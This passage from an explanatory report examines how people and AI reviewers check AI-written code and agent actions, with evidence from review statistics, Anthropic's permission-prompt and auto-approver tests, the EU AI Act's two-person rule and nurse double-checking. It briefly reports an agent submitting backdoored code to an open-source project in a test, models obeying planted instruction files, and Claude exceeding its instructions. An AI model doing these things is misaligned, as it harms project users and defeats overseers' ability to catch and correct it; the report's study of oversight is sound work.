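Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. If developers had kept their total reviewing time the same, the time available for each pull request would have fallen to:

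1 / 2.09 ≈ 48% of the earlier level

The number of reviewers also grew, to 1.5 times its earlier level, but the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times. If each reviewer had kept spending the same total time on review, the time available per pull request would again have been about 48% of its earlier level (1.5 / 3.1). Because the changes were also larger, the time per changed line would have fallen further.

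He and colleagues did not measure this halving directly. They had timestamps for when reviews began and when pull requests closed, but the time between the two includes nights, meetings and waiting, and nobody recorded how many minutes reviewers spent reading.

The records do show that attention became more uneven. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 after it. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with human comments rose from about 39 to about 65.

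A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say, but the approval satisfies an approval rule whether or not they did. As described, neither GitHub's second-approver rule for Copilot nor Amazon's reported senior-approval rule sets a minimum amount of reading.

The fall in human review had no obvious effect on quality. Reverts, which undo a merged change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. The merge rate fell by six percentage points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterwards. Developers opened more bug fixes in the following week, but new features increased by nearly the same amount.

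This is a serious argument for reviewing less. If human review had been catching many severe errors, a ninefold rise in unreviewed changes should have produced more reverts. But people only revert problems they notice, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The study had no records of outages or vulnerabilities, so it provides evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but little evidence about slow or hidden damage.

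The company's overall delays fell because more changes avoided the review queue, not because reviewers read faster. Among changes that received written comments from a human, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the increase.

### Agents' pull requests in open-source projects

Public repositories show a similar pattern, though it is less certain what reviewers did. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments. A maintainer can read and merge a change without leaving a comment, so some of the apparently unreviewed changes did have a human reader.

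*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter. Changes with traces of AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to have a formal review by another person. The gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, for both human-written and AI-written changes. The overall load may therefore affect review more than who wrote the change.

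*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same reviewers over time, analysing 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

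Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated, checking less after many uneventful approvals. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have approved more without inspecting less thoroughly or commenting less. This argument is weak, because reviewers mostly comment when they find problems. If agents had started writing better code, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

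Reviewers don't always spend less effort on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not differ, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

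All these figures show how many changes people reviewed, commented on or approved, but not what share of the defects reviewers found. Measuring that share would require planting flaws, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts.

Human review can stop a determined attack. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test submitted malicious code to a real project, but a bystander warned about it and the maintainer closed the pull request.

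### Shared errors between AI reviewers

Many organisations have responded to the extra volume by adding AI reviewers. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it catches what the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 10% get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both.

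Two AI reviewers are likely to share some errors. Copies of one model have the same training, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code. Both reviewers may also load the same misleading text. Most models in the *GitInject* tests followed planted instruction files, so a second reviewer that loaded the same file could easily follow it too. Double checks of medicines in hospitals raise a similar question about how independent the second check is.

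Direct measurements of how often two AI code reviewers miss the same flaw are hard to find. Anthropic's planted commands allow a related comparison between a person and a model. The company published enough totals to calculate how often both caught a command, only the person did, only the model did, or neither did.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
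| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, but they caught only six. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the model's 89.0% alone. Two models' errors would probably overlap more than a person's and a model's do, although this test can't show by how much.

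An earlier Anthropic test shows why running a similar model again may not help. The automatic approver missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A second copy reading the same conversation could easily make the same mistake.

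The approver already works in two stages, and the second can overturn blocks made by the first. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. A second check that can only remove objections makes a system more convenient but less strict, so a check meant to improve safety needs to be able to add them.

Designers can make reviewers' errors less similar by giving each one different information. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the approver so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision, and found that the approver did worse when it could read the explanations. A code reviewer could likewise judge a change without seeing the author agent's description of it. Ordinary tests and programs such as CodeQL find flaws differently from a language model, so they are less likely to miss the same ones.

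AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of reviewers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded, so the survey can't show what their workload would have been without it.

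### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to have people read only the riskiest changes. Suppose a team receives 100 changes, five of them harmful, and has time to read 21 carefully. The team will read about one harmful change if it picks the 21 at random, but four if a sorting system puts four of the five among them.

The team still has to recognise the harmful changes it reads. In Yan's experiment, the model that decided when to ask sorted perfectly, passing all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. At that rate, a team that read four harmful changes would reject about two. The figure is only a rough guide, because the participants weren't programmers or reviewing code, but it shows that sorting can improve what reaches a reviewer without improving the reviewer's judgement.

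A team that relies on sorting should also read a few randomly chosen changes from the low-risk group. Otherwise it has no regular way to find harmful changes that the system ranked as safe. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, but did not test a method of choosing them.

Another remedy is to make changes smaller. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or ones that affected many files. This supports smaller changes, but it doesn't show that reviewers find more flaws in them. Splitting a 600-line change into ten parts leaves the same number of lines to read and adds nine approvals. It can also hide a flaw that appears only when two parts work together. Splitting helps most when each part makes sense by itself and the team can reject one without losing the others. At He and colleagues' company,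 changes grew instead, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

The evidence for reducing the number of prompts is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse late in their sessions, which suggests that fewer prompts would help. But even early on they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so eliminating fatigue would still leave most of those commands undetected. In Yan's experiment, the designs with 10 or 11 prompts blocked no more overreach than the one with 18.

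The design in which people set rules in advance did worst, mainly because people postponed the decisions. They could allow a type of action, forbid it or choose to be asked each time, and 81% of their rules were of the last kind. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, yet they felt about as much in control as people using the other designs. A rule reduces the load on a person only if it allows or forbids an action outright, as a ban on deleting production data does.

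Anthropic addresses this by letting its automatic approver handle most of the prompts. Automatic approval became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those with automatic approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

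Giving people better information may help more than showing them fewer prompts. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected the exact changes an agent had made were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. This is a correlation, and careful people may do both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people want to know whether an action matches what they asked for and whether they can undo it. A prompt that reads "this will permanently delete 1,206 customer records" makes it clear that the action can't be undone, which a database command doesn't. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel the action, so that the agent asks for a decision only when a mistake would be hard to repair.

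## The two-person check in the EU AI Act

GitHub, Replit and Amazon can relax the approval rules they chose, but the European Union has put a two-person rule into law for one kind of AI system. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation may not act on certain biometric matches until at least two people have separately verified them. The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice. But hospitals have asked nurses to double-check medicines for decades, and researchers have counted how often the second nurse checks independently.

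### High-risk systems

The Act's human oversight rules cover high-risk AI systems. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, hiring and credit scoring among the areas covered. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but must document that assessment and register the system.

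Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. A language model that labels bug reports would not normally be high-risk, but the same model could be if a company used it to rank job applicants. The two-person rule covers only some high-risk systems and does not cover coding agents such as Copilot.

The two-person check covers remote biometric identification, the first use in Annex III. These systems identify people without their active involvement by comparing faces, voices or other physical features with a database. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that checks its owner's face.

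The European Commission's *Biometrics* classifies a system as high-risk if a stadium operator uses it to identify offenders in an incident during a match by comparing camera images with a database. A camera at the entrance that checks arriving fans against a list of banned people is outside the category, because the fans actively step in front of it. A false match there could keep the wrong person out, but Article 14(5) would not require two people to check it. The category does include systems that find public figures in a broadcaster's archive, where a mistake would usually do less harm.

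### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

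Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not change what they do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without looking closely.

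Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need (the European Commission's *Article 26* lists all of the deployer's duties). Without authority, a checker could spot a false match but be unable to stop the organisation from acting on it. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions per person.

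### Two people before anyone acts

Suppose a football club searches its camera footage after a fight, and the system wrongly identifies someone in it as Daniel, a fan in the club's database. Article 14(5) requires oversight measures that keep the club from acting or making any decision based on that match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If either of them rejects the match, the club can't use it to ban Daniel.

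Article 14(5) requires approval before the club acts on a match, but it does not restrict who may start a search. One employee could run the search alone, or search for every face in the stand, without that approval. The rule therefore does not prevent the loss of privacy from the search itself.

The rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences, according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The employee who ran the search can therefore give one of the two confirmations, so the minimum is two people in total, the same as for a Copilot change in a repository that requires one approval.

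The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these settings, for example by leading to an arrest or a refusal at the border. If the police searched the same footage, national law could let them act on the match to Daniel without a second person's confirmation.

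Under Article 26, police who use a remote biometric identification system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. This is closer to a trigger restriction than the two-person check is, although the search can begin before anyone authorises it. The police don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output, but the article doesn't specify how much human checking or other evidence is enough.

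The European Union's 2026 amendment set new dates for the high-risk rules after the EU found that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The rules apply to Annex III uses, including remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, and to safety components of products from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A club that installed face recognition in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without the two-person check if it made no significant design changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

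### One false match, checked twice

How much the second person helps Daniel depends on whether that person judges the match separately. In this example, which uses invented figures, the club's two checkers, Nina and Omar, each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches when they work alone.

In an independent check, Omar compares the two photographs without knowing what Nina decided. If his mistakes are unrelated to hers, they both confirm only 1% of false matches. In a dependent check, Nina tells Omar that the man is Daniel and asks him to confirm it. If Omar always follows her, they both confirm 10% of false matches, the same share as Nina alone.

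Keeping Nina and Omar apart doesn't guarantee the 1% figure, because some false matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 false matches the two faces are fairly different, and each checker confirms only 2% of these. In the other 100 the faces are nearly identical, and each checker confirms 82%. Each of them still confirms 100 false matches in total, or 10%, but the expected number that both confirm is:

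900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 68

| Arrangement (invented figures) | False matches confirmed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One person checks | 100 |
| Two people check, and their mistakes are unrelated | 10 |
| Two people check separately, but 100 of the matches are very hard | 68 |
| The second person always follows the first | 100 |

The hard cases are especially a problem in face recognition, because the system searches the database for the most similar face and so tends to find lookalikes. Nina and Omar also both know the system has proposed a match, so automation bias could lead them to the same mistake even if they never speak. The club could reduce this effect by showing Omar several similar faces without marking the one the system chose.

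A second independent check also rejects some correct matches that the first check accepted. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 9.75% of true matches will fail at least one check (1 − 0.95²). If Omar always follows Nina, the figure stays at 5%. A manager who looked only at how many offenders the club identified would therefore prefer the dependent check.

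Article 14(5) requires people to verify the match "separately" but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. If Omar merely endorses Nina's conclusion, he has hardly verified the match separately, but the record would contain the same two names as if he had.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers call the second check independent if the second nurse verifies the details without help from the first, and primed if the first nurse shares information that could influence the result.

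*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Ten were observational, two were randomised trials in hospitals and one was a randomised trial with a simulated patient. None measured whether patients suffered less harm. Only three studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

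The reviewers rated three studies as good quality. In one, a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses checked. Nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check, so other differences between the doses may explain part of that result. The second was the simulation, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the procedure.

The largest trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. But Koyama and colleagues point out that the trial relied on voluntary incident reports for some types of error and probably missed many of those errors.

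In the simulation, researchers planted two errors and watched whether 43 pairs of nurses noticed them. Nurses noticed a wrong dose in 9% of cases with a single check and 33% with a double check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. The differences are large, but the sample was too small to estimate them precisely.

They are also larger than adding a second independent nurse should produce. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent nurses should catch about 17% (1 − 0.91²). By the same calculation, they should catch about 79% of wrong drugs. Chance could explain the gap, but so could the design, because the double-check group gave insulin, the single-check group gave a different drug, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Within the trial, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed checks did, which supports the reasoning behind keeping Nina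 and Omar apart.

### How often the second check was independent

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) provides a count of errors that most earlier studies lacked. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital and recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

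Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Check on doses that required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always did the required double check, but the second nurse almost never judged the dose independently. Double-checking had no statistically significant association with errors on these doses. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is good evidence that primed checks brought no large benefit in this hospital, but 36 independent checks are far too few to show what effect independent checking would have had.

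Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower on these doses than on doses that weren't double-checked. Independence can't explain much of this difference, because the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions reports that only 1.7% of the optional checks were independent. Nurses may have asked for a second opinion when they had real doubts, and their colleagues may have looked harder as a result. Careful nurses may also have asked for more checks and made fewer mistakes.

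Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, so hospitals have a strong incentive to shorten them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's units, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. They lacked the time and staff for independent checks, and some thought many medicines were too familiar to need a second check. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse as barriers to double-checking.

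### From medicines to face matches

The hospital studies are most relevant to how organisations behave under a two-person rule. A club or a private security company would face the same pressure to get the second confirmation quickly, especially if most matches are correct. Rank could also matter. Koyama and colleagues describe junior nurses who failed to correct a senior colleague's error, and a new security guard might be just as reluctant to contradict the head of security. Article 26's requirement that reviewers have authority addresses this only if the guard can reject a match without repercussions.

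The error rates transfer much less well. A nurse can check a dose against a written order and get a definite answer, but two photographs of similar faces may leave doubt. That doubt could make a second opinion more valuable, or it could make the second person more likely to defer to the first. In a hospital the second nurse mostly checks a colleague, but Nina and Omar would both be checking a machine, so they could share a bias before either spoke.

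The permission-prompt experiments are more relevant here because their participants were checking an AI system. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, and Yan's participants let through about 40% of the overreach even when asked about every action. But neither experiment involved comparing faces or had a second person check the same request, so we can't tell from them how much Omar's check would add to Nina's.

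Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that the two-person check works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well the oversight works. Under a checklist that required only that two people had confirmed each result, 93.5% of the mandatory checks in Westbrook's hospital would have passed, although almost none were independent.

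A performance test could instead plant known false matches among real ones and compare pairs of checkers who see each other's answers with pairs who don't. Under the invented figures, a pair would make about one joint mistake in 100 planted matches if their errors are unrelated, and about ten if the second person always follows the first. A test of that size would usually be enough to distinguish those two cases, but not to reliably distinguish ten joint mistakes from the seven expected in the example with nearly identical faces. For that, a regulator would need several hundred planted matches, including many lookalikes.
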